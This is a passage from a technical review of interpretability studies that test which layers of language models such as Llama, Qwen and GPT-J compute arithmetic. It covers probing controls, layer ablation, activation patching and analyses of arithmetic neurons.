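The second row is closer to a linear probe, which also leaves everything below it unchanged. On the remainder task, training only the output step gave 48% accuracy on the training problems but did no better than guessing on new ones. A linear probe on a fully random model is therefore unlikely to learn this kind of addition by itself. The first row calls for more caution, because training the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as in fully trained models, and the random layers could then combine them. If a model's first layer turned out to add numbers, much of that ability might come from the embeddings. A researcher could test this by randomising that layer, retraining the embeddings and measuring how much of the ability returned.

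### Another model's hidden states

A probe may also succeed because of information in the question itself. For example, a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a problem could be detecting that the problem is hard for models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model wrote any answer, and the probes covered every fifth layer and the last one.

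Across all questions, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so signs of one model's success also predicted the others'. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still used probes trained on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

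On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better than the other model's for facts. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable from about layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth. For mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage at any depth. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the difference stayed near zero throughout. On GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school problems, the other model's hidden states did better at most depths, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of these questions.

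If a probe on a low layer can predict whether a model will solve a problem, the model has not necessarily begun to solve it, because the same prediction can be made from a different model that reads the same question. Part of the signal seems to come from vocabulary. The probes kept much of their accuracy on MATH problems stripped down to nouns and names, but not on GSM1K problems, so the structure of the GSM1K problems matters more.

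The results do not rule out reasoning that the models share. If two models make the same calculation, both will have the result in their hidden states. When one model is right and the other wrong, a sign of the mistake might appear only in the hidden states of the model that makes it. The probes found no such sign by the end of the question. This test would not detect errors that arise later, while the model writes its solution.

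### Reasoning prompts and recall prompts

The first layers can score high on a task that sounds like detecting reasoning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model, 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. A single direction in the hidden states separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.99 in the first layer and 1.0 from about layer 18 onward. The gap between bottom and top layers is even smaller than in the LLaMA 2 study.

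Wording can explain nearly all of this. A classifier using only word frequencies, without a language model, reached 0.991. Nabi had chosen prompts so that the two groups were similar in length, and length alone reached only 0.66, compared with 0.994 in an earlier version without this matching. Nabi suggests that the early layers retain much of the text's surface form, including differences in vocabulary and format between the collections the prompts came from. The labels also mark the type of question, not whether the model reasons about it, and a model could recognise a mathematics problem perfectly without being able to solve it.

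A stricter test uses prompts whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports such a test for probes that use Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to predict what kinds of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got 60% completely right, compared with 36% to 39% for three classifiers that used only the text. The probes must therefore have used something in the hidden states that those classifiers could not extract from the text. A similar set for Nabi's task could include factual questions full of numbers and reasoning problems that sound like trivia.

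### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe passes all these controls, the model may not use what the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with activation patching in a 12-layer model that counts objects in images. The model treats patches of the image as tokens and takes its prediction from one additional token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the number of objects from this token with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing the token's hidden state with one from an image with a different number of objects changed the prediction only when the replacement was made in the final layers.

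The patches that contained objects showed nearly the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from them poorly, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count accurately, but copying the patches had no effect. If Huang and Chang had used only probes, they would have looked for the count in the wrong places.

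*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could decode many features of the puzzles from the model's hidden states, some of them from the earliest steps. Removing the directions the probes used had only weak effects, often comparable to those of removing random directions.

Interventions need controls too. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers tried to change a model's answer by shifting its hidden states at layer 20 in the direction that a probe associated with a different answer. As planned in advance, they checked the method at the position where the model gives its answer, where a shift should have an effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model ignores the information or the method was too weak to alter it.

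## What fails when layers are removed or skipped

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so it cannot show which layers mathematics depends on. A more direct test is to take a layer out and see whether the model can still solve problems. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did this by zero-ablation, which sets every weight in one layer's attention and feed-forward steps to zero. Both steps then output zero ($a_l = m_l = 0$), which leaves

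$$h_l = h_{l-1}.$$

Removing a layer means passing its input unchanged to the next layer, and all the layers above it run as usual. Skipping a layer has the same effect, and researchers can skip it at only some tokens.

An early readout at layer 1 is an extreme case of layer removal, so the first-layer score of LLaMA 2 7B is its score with 31 of its 32 layers removed. Most ablation experiments instead remove one layer and keep the rest. They can show that a model needs a layer for mathematics, but not that the layer could do any mathematics by itself.

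### Why removing a layer can mislead

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zeroing a component that contributes nothing to a task can still give later layers inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that relevant layers may then fail, which makes the zeroed component look more important than it is. A common alternative, mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over many texts.

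*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) analyses the problem for single neurons. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Setting it to 4 would remove the difference. Setting it to 0 would push it past the value for false statements, so later layers would receive an exaggerated sign that the statement is false.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found 52 neurons and similar small components that counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, so part of the behaviour survives.

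A drop in mathematics after removing a layer is therefore more informative if other abilities survive the same removal.

### Layers that written solutions depend on

Nepal and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32. The models wrote out solutions to 1,000 problems from GSM8K and to the 500 harder problems in MATH500. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama (layers counted from 0), cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%.

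Nepal and colleagues tested each model in four versions. One had only learned to predict text. The other three had been trained further, one on instructions, one on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and one by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The same layers mattered in all four versions, at every level of difficulty. They conclude that general initial training determines which layers mathematics depends on, and that later training refines what these layers do.

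The mistakes suggest that the models lose some of their ability to do arithmetic, while still writing fluently and setting up a sensible solution. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly decides to divide 120 by 0.4, but gets 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculates 20 ÷ 8 as 4 and later 480 ÷ 60 as 96.

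Members of the same group followed this up in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They gave models 200 small problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) - 6, and measured the probability of the correct digit with each layer removed in turn. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered both this probability and the accuracy, and the drops matched those on GSM8K. The model had to produce only one token, so the failure cannot come from losing track of a long solution. News summaries, by contrast, stayed about as good unless the removed layer was one the model needs for any coherent text.

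These layers may therefore matter more for calculation than for reasoning, in the sense of deciding what to calculate. Neither study separates the two abilities systematically, and a few sample solutions cannot show how often the plan stays correct without these layers.

Nepal and colleagues also examined how the hidden states change at these depths. They grouped the tokens of a long mathematical prompt by how similar their hidden states were, then compared the groups at each layer with those after the first layer. The groups changed most between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. They hardly changed on factual questions. The team suggests that the critical layers relate different kinds of tokens to one another, such as numbers and operators, but calls this a preliminary hypothesis because it rests on a single prompt for each task.

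### Removing the lowest layers

Without layer 1, the second from the bottom, Qwen can't write coherent text. Removing either of Llama's first two layers has the same effect. Removing only the feed-forward step from layer 1 in Qwen or layer 2 in Llama also causes complete failure, while removing the attention step does less harm. When a model fails completely, its accuracy in mathematics falls to zero along with everything else, so the experiment doesn't show whether these layers have a specific role in mathematics.

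Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the damage on ordinary Wikipedia text using perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as the model gives the actual next tokens less probability. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 27 to 29 raised perplexity from 19 to 35, and removing layers 1 to 3 raised it to 4,859. Removing layers 1 to 4 raised it only to 785. Since removing an extra layer did less damage, the increase in perplexity cannot measure only what the removed layers contributed. It also reflects how badly the remaining layers process unfamiliar input.

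Kim and Lim express this dependence between layers in a formula. If $u_i(h)$ is the update that layer $i$ computes from a hidden state $h$, then removing layer $i$ changes the update of the next layer $j$ by

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = u_j(h + u_i(h)) - u_j(h).$$

If the layers worked independently, $\delta_{ij}$ would be zero. In Pythia-6.9B, training increased its size from 30% to 54% of the size of layer $j$'s normal update. A layer near the bottom has almost the whole stack above it, so removing it can disturb nearly every later computation.

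Removing the lowest layers damages some models more than others. In Amber-7B, removing layers 1 and 2 raised perplexity from 11 to 27, while removing layers 27 and 28 raised it to 56. It would be interesting to test whether Amber can still do arithmetic without its lowest layers, because the breakdown of all text that usually follows their removal would not obscure the result.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows the usual pattern in Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components, which also carry information along the text. Removing the state-space components from the lowest third of the layers reduced GSM8K accuracy from 40% to 2%. But it also reduced scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense to between 25% and 29%, close to chance with four options. Removing attention from the middle third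 reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, and the paper suggests that attention at this depth is especially important for mathematical reasoning.

### Likelihood scores and written answers

The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored their answers to MMLU exam questions in three ways. Two methods compare likelihoods, and in the third the model writes until it reaches an answer. With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was missing. When the models wrote their answers, accuracy also fell substantially when middle and deep layers were removed.

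On HellaSwag, which was scored by likelihood, removing an early layer from Llama lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B wrote out solutions, accuracy fell by more than 50 points when certain layers were removed, including layers 6, 23 and 35. Layer 6 is in the lowest fifth of this 36-layer model, which makes it the best candidate in these experiments for an early layer with a special role in mathematics. However, the paper does not test whether the model still writes coherent text without it.

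Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers, but some of their results fit this poorly. When Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote solutions to GSM8K, both were most sensitive to the removal of shallow and middle layers, with scores dropping by 60 points or more. Song and colleagues write that the deeper layers mostly stabilise the result. Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement. Nepal and colleagues also found Llama's critical layers near the middle and Qwen's much higher up. Removing shallow layers may lower scores simply because the models can no longer write coherent text.

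These results weaken the claim about LLaMA 2's first layer, which rests on likelihood scores. If a likelihood score barely changes when a model loses a layer it needs to write correct solutions, then similar scores at the first and last layers are weak evidence that the two are similarly good at mathematics. The earliest layers do matter under likelihood scoring, but this doesn't support the claim, because the higher layers were still present in these experiments.

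Likelihood scores can show that the middle layers matter if the answer has to be calculated. Shrestha and colleagues used likelihoods in their single-digit test, and the middle layers of Llama mattered a great deal. On MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, Song and colleagues found moderate drops of up to 6 points when early layers were removed, and the losses continued into the middle layers. In MPS-Rea, however, only a few tokens of each solution need calculation, so they can easily have little effect on the solution's total likelihood.

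Multiple-choice scores can understate the damage from removing many layers at once. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on answers from the intact model. It regained nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require it to write text. Even when they trained it specifically on GSM8K solutions, it reached only 51.5% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

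Researchers could easily run a similar check on MPS-Rea by removing the middle layers of LLaMA 2 7B one at a time, measuring how well the model writes solutions to GSM8K problems, and scoring MPS-Rea again at the last layer. If the MPS-Rea score stayed near 47% while the written solutions failed, the test would fail to measure much of what the model needs to solve these problems.

### What later tokens use

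A late layer might compute a result for later tokens to build on, or it might only adjust the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer and measured how much the updates of the layers above it changed. If $u_l = a_l + m_l$ is the normal update of layer $l$ and $\bar u_l$ is its update when a lower layer is missing, the effect is

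$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}.$$

They took the largest effect over 10 examples from GSM8K, in case some layers matter only rarely. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the updates at the tokens after it.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. But layers in this half were about as important as the lower ones for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction, while the first half gathers information and may build intermediate results. They found a similar division in other Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model combined information from different tokens only from about layer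 40 onward.

This is compatible with the results for written solutions, where Qwen's critical layer for mathematics is the 24th of 28. A late layer can be essential to a written solution just by getting the current number right. Csordás and colleagues kept the text the same when they skipped a layer, so the change could reach later tokens only through attention. But when a model writes its own solution, a wrong prediction becomes part of the text. In the problem about Joy, Qwen wrote 2,400 instead of 300 and then converted 2,400 minutes into hours.

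This would also help explain why Song and colleagues saw more damage when the models wrote their answers than when they were scored on likelihood. Likelihood scoring uses ready-made text, such as the finished solutions in MPS-Rea, so one bad prediction does not change the text that follows.

The first layer's update points in a direction almost unrelated to that of the existing hidden state. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layer mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens.

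### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model builds later steps of a calculation on earlier ones within a single pass, harder problems should depend on higher layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from bottom to top, the score would be 2, and with the effects in reverse order it would be 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of facts a question requires the model to combine. Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small increase.

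They also replaced one token's hidden state at a time with an average hidden state and checked up to which layer this still changed the answer. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the calculation in order, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered into higher layers than the others.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to models of different sizes and to models trained to write long chains of thought. One of its measures compares the direction of each layer's update with that of the hidden state. In the lower part of a model, many updates partly cancel the hidden state, and higher up they mostly strengthen it. The table gives the point where this switch occurs, as a share of the model's depth. AIME 2024 is a difficult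 high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64% | 61% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56% | 65% | 65% |
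| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 67% | 73% |

The share changes little with size, and the four models trained to write long chains of thought (the lower half of the table) do not switch later overall. Nor is the share consistently higher on competition problems than on grade-school problems. Hu and colleagues infer that long chains of thought improve reasoning by adding passes, without making each pass deeper. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. By a measure based on early readouts, the effective depth of the smallest DeepSeek model was 7% on GSM8K but 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME.

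A more controlled experiment gave a partly different result. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that required combining 2 to 10 relationships into a one-word answer, such as "grandson". In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, early readouts showed plausible answers several layers sooner for the easier stories than for the harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. But family words became readable only around two-thirds of the way up, so even the answers to easier stories appeared well above the lowest layers.

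Extra depth can help even if a model doesn't normally adjust its depth to the problem. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) lets models skip some layers and repeat others, and finds that harder problems more often require such changes. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these used more layers for later steps of a calculation, which shows that the architecture doesn't force a fixed depth.

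### Teaching new arithmetic to only some layers

Freezing layers during training avoids the damage of removing them. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the LLaMA 2 study, taught models false rules of arithmetic using only bare calculations. One rule adds 3 to every sum, so 4 + 6 becomes 13. The researchers then gave the models word problems, such as how many cows a farmer with 4 has after buying 6 more. A model that turns the story into a sum before solving it should answer 13.

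To find out which layers this depends on, the researchers trained a version of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model with 32 layers, while keeping some layers frozen. As they froze more of the lower layers, accuracy on bare calculations and word problems declined together, never differing by more than 15 points. When they froze the upper layers, the model still learned the false rules for bare calculations, but its accuracy on word problems fell steeply. With 27 layers frozen, the gap reached 80 points. They conclude that the lower layers have enough capacity to fit the false rules but cannot abstract a calculation from a story.

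This doesn't show that the lowest five layers can add. The frozen layers above them still ran and could still do ordinary addition. The lower layers might have learned to change the representation of one number, for example from 6 to 9, so that when the upper layers added 4, they got 13. This would work on bare calculations, where a plus sign stands between the numbers, but in a word problem the lower layers would first have to recognise from the story that it calls for addition.

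The failure on word problems fits the view that this recognition happens in higher layers. But the lower layers may also have learned a rule tied to the format of the training examples, and training on both formats could have taught them to handle word problems too. The experiment used only one small model, and the paper describes the results as preliminary.

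## Tracing where a sum is computed

Removing a layer takes away everything it does, so the damage does not show which part of its work a sum depends on. In *All for One*, Mamidanna and colleagues instead let the lower layers of Llama-3-8B run as usual, then erased only what each token's hidden state contained about the other numbers in the problem.

### Averaging out the other numbers

The main test used problems of the form A + B + C with whole numbers from 0 to 100, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". After the first $l$ layers, the researchers replaced the hidden state at each position $t$ with an average:

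$$\tilde h_l(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,h_l(x',t) \;\big|\; x'_t = x_t\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the actual problem, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $x'$ is a random problem of the same form that also has $x_t$ at position $t$. The remaining layers then ran on the averages.

At the position of 20, the average covers problems that begin with sums such as "7 + 20" and "88 + 20". If the hidden state there included the subtotal A + B as one of its values, that value would be 62 in a problem that begins "42 + 20" and 27 in one that begins "7 + 20". Since A is 50 on average, the averaged state would contain 70 in both cases, and no later layer could recover the first number from it. The average keeps what the problems have in common, such as the value of 20 and its place as the second number in a sum. At the equals sign, all three numbers vary, so every problem gets the same averaged state.

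Averaging removes the information completely, because the new state depends only on the token and its position in the problem. A probe, by contrast, can fail even when the information is still present in another form.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, which Mamidanna and colleagues number from 0. Accuracy stayed high when they averaged after up to 15 layers (layers 0 to 14) and collapsed at 16. They then also restricted attention from layer 15 on. Every token except the last could attend only to itself and the start marker, and the last token could attend to the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact model solves.

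The same restrictions gave these results on other problems. "Kept" is the share of the intact model's correct answers that the stripped-down model also gets right.

| Problem | Llama-3-8B, intact | Kept | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
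| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The low figure for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B is probably weak evidence about depth, since the intact model rarely solves these problems and Llama-3.1-8B keeps nearly all its correct answers on them. Two-number addition does worse than three-number addition, which is odd if the numbers have to be brought together early. The prompt format seems to contribute, because Llama-3-8B kept 100% of its correct answers when the prompt was "The sum of 42 and 20 is".

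Multiplication is the clearest exception. The loss could mean that Llama starts to combine the factors in its lower layers, or that multiplication needs more than the two layers of transfer the test allows.

### What the early layers still have to do

Llama-3-8B can solve the three-number sums without combining the numbers of a particular problem in its first 15 layers, such as by forming the subtotal 62 at the position of 20. The intact model might still combine them in those layers, since the test shows only that its correct answers don't depend on it.

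The early layers are still essential. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of keeping the numbers apart for 15 layers. One copied the embeddings directly to layer 15, and another averaged over random tokens instead of other sums. The remaining two ran each token through the layers with access only to itself and the start marker. The model solved none of the problems with any of these methods.

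The researchers conclude that the early layers do work common to all problems of one form, such as processing each number's value and recognising that the prompt calls for three-number arithmetic. Averaging preserves this work because the random problems have the same form as the real one. The random problems also have the same operators, so the test does not show when information about a plus or minus sign reaches the equals sign.

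### Patching one step at a time

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already reached a similar picture with activation patching. They worked mainly with GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They asked it a question such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward step at one token with the output from a question about other numbers. If $r'$ is the correct answer to the first question and $r$ is the answer to the other one, the effect of the patch is

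$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(r)\,/\,P_{\text{before}}(r) \;+\; P_{\text{before}}(r')\,/\,P_{\text{after}}(r')}{2} - 1,$$

where $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the model's probabilities without and with the patch. If a patch raised $r$ from 1% to 4% and lowered $r'$ from 80% to 40%, the effect would be (4 + 2) / 2 − 1 = 2.

The formula can exaggerate differences between layers when it divides by a small probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which repeats the arithmetic experiment in GPT-J, reports this problem and notes that results can also depend on how researchers alter the input. Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the formula and with differences in log-probability.

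Three kinds of step had a large effect. One was the first feed-forward step at the number tokens. The other two, both at the last token, were attention in layers 11 to 18 and the feed-forward steps around layer 20.

Stolfo and colleagues then used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to separate the numbers from the result. With these pairs, a step should still have an effect if it carries the numbers, but not if it carries only the result. The first feed-forward step and the attention steps kept their effect. At the last token, the upper half of the model went from producing 40.2% of the total feed-forward effect to 4.4%. Attention therefore carries the numbers to the last token, and the feed-forward steps there produce the result.

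Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in the original LLaMA 7B, where the share fell from 36.1% to 7.5%. Of these results, this one is the closest to LLaMA 2, because both models split numbers into digits. However, they tested LLaMA only on problems with one-digit answers.

The patch puts information about a different number at that token, so any step that processes the number would have an effect. The large effect of the first feed-forward step therefore doesn't mean that the step performs addition.

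### Neurons that respond to patterns in numbers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined this first step in Llama-3-8B by studying its neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward step, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =". About 1% of these neurons were enough for the model's arithmetic. One responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. Each depends on a single number. So the lowest layer does some useful mathematical work by classifying numbers, but it doesn't combine them.

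Nikankin and colleagues also identified the parts of attention that move the numbers. An attention step consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of where it copies from. One head in layer 2 copies information about the operator to the last token, one in layer 16 copies the first number, and one in layer 15 copies the second. Mamidanna and colleagues found the same two number-copying heads with their own method, along with another in layer 15 for the third number. They could remove 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of the intact model and still get 98.8% accuracy on A + B + C.

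The heads may also explain the weak results on multiplication. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six heads, but multiplication needs 20, spread from layer 2 to layer 22. The stripped-down model blocks some of these heads because they come too early and others because they come too late, so its weak results can't show which group matters.

Once the numbers have arrived, neurons in the upper half of the layers produce the answer. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the probability of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In each layer from 16 upward, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, are enough for one operator. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that this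 type covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The model didn't fail completely, partly because other types of neuron still raised the probability of the right answer.

They also trained probes to read the answer at every layer and position. The probes reached high accuracy only at the last token, and only from about the middle of the model onward. The next table compares these layers with those in which Mamidanna and colleagues let information about the numbers reach the last token.

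| Model | Layers in total | Numbers reach the last token | Probe can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15–16 | from 16 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | not tested | from 39 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9–15 | from 14 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 9–16 | from 17 |

The transfer layers are less certain for Pythia and GPT-J, where the stripped-down models kept only 62% and 65% of the correct additions.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the probing with newer Llama models. They also studied neurons from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B upward, but their probe first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29. It passed 50% at layer 18 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and at layer 14 of 16 in the 1B model. The exact starting point depends on the threshold and the probe, but in every version of the test it is well above the lowest layers.

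### Two accounts of the addition itself

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method than a bag of heuristics, based on the circles that probes find in number embeddings. They model a number's hidden state as a fixed linear transformation of nine values: the number itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

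A model can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, it places 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

A hidden state stores the cosines and sines of these angles, not the angles themselves. To get the new position, the model needs something like

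$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The products on the right are out of reach for a weighted sum of the stored values, but a feed-forward step can approximate them.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into a prediction. As evidence, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in artificial hidden states built from the helix formula. At some layers, a state built from the nine values for the sum worked better than a 27-value general-purpose summary of the real state.

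The helix formula worked much better on a number's hidden state after layer 0 than on its embedding. This fits the finding that the first feed-forward step adds features to each number.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace a model's feed-forward steps with a component that imitates them but has parts that are easier to interpret, called features, then trace how the active features influence one another and the output. One feature in Claude is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5, like an entry in an addition table, according to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Naganna and colleagues summarise the result as two pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for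 its finer detail. If the rough pathway narrows the sum to the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

These accounts disagree about how regular the method is, but they may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for all results ending in 5 counts as a heuristic in one account and as a point on a circle in the other. The open models provide better evidence than Claude about which layers compute the sum, because researchers can alter their layers one by one. GPT-J and Llama bring the numbers together at the last token, in layers well above the lowest.

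### When removing early attention ruins the answer

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, reported results that seem to contradict this. They gave LLaMA 3.2-3B expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operators, such as "2 * (3 + 4) =", and kept the 4,401 it solved. Then they set the attention output to zero in one layer at a time. Without attention in layer 0, 95.7% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was 42.2% for layer 1, 21.1% for layer 5 and 24.2% for layer 7, while removing attention in any layer above 19 had little effect.

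Zeroing and averaging remove different things. We can split any output $a$ of an attention step into two parts:

$$a = \bar a + (a - \bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is its average over similar problems with the same token. Suppose that, in every sum, layer 0 adds 10 to some value in the hidden state, plus 1 if the first number is large or minus 1 if it is small. Averaging leaves the 10 and erases only the information about the first number. Zeroing erases the 10 as well, so later layers receive a value that they never met in training.

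Mamidanna and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in Llama-3-8B. Cutting off all exchange between tokens in the early layers reduced accuracy to zero, although averaging in those layers did almost no harm. They also found that blocking attention to the start marker alone severely reduced accuracy, and zeroing an attention step blocks that attention too. The 95.7% figure therefore doesn't show that layer 0 combines numbers. The damage might not be specific to arithmetic either, since Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues do not report whether the model could still process ordinary text.

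The same study found intermediate results inside the model, such as 7 in the example above. An early readout showed them for 63.6% of the problems, in layers 16 to 27 of 28, and only after feed-forward steps. This is compatible with the averaging test, because the model can gather the numbers at the last token halfway through its layers, then compute the subtotal there before the final result. The test is evidence against a subtotal that forms early at another token and that the answer depends on.

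A further result is harder to place. A linear probe could estimate the intermediate result well after layer 0. But a linear probe can add numbers by itself, and it can even approximate a product. Suppose a hidden state holds two digits $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9, and the probe has to estimate their product. The best linear estimate is

$$5b + 5c - 25,$$

which explains 88% of the variation in $b \times c$ without any multiplication.

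Another probe predicted with 100% accuracy, after the attention step of layer 0, whether the model has to evaluate an operator first or second. That step can detect an opening bracket to the left of an operator, which often settles the order. It cannot work out the order in general, because at the multiplication sign the model has read only "2 *" in both "2 * 3 + 4" and "2 * (3 + 4)", and multiplication comes first only in the former. The perfect score must come from a set of expressions without such pairs.

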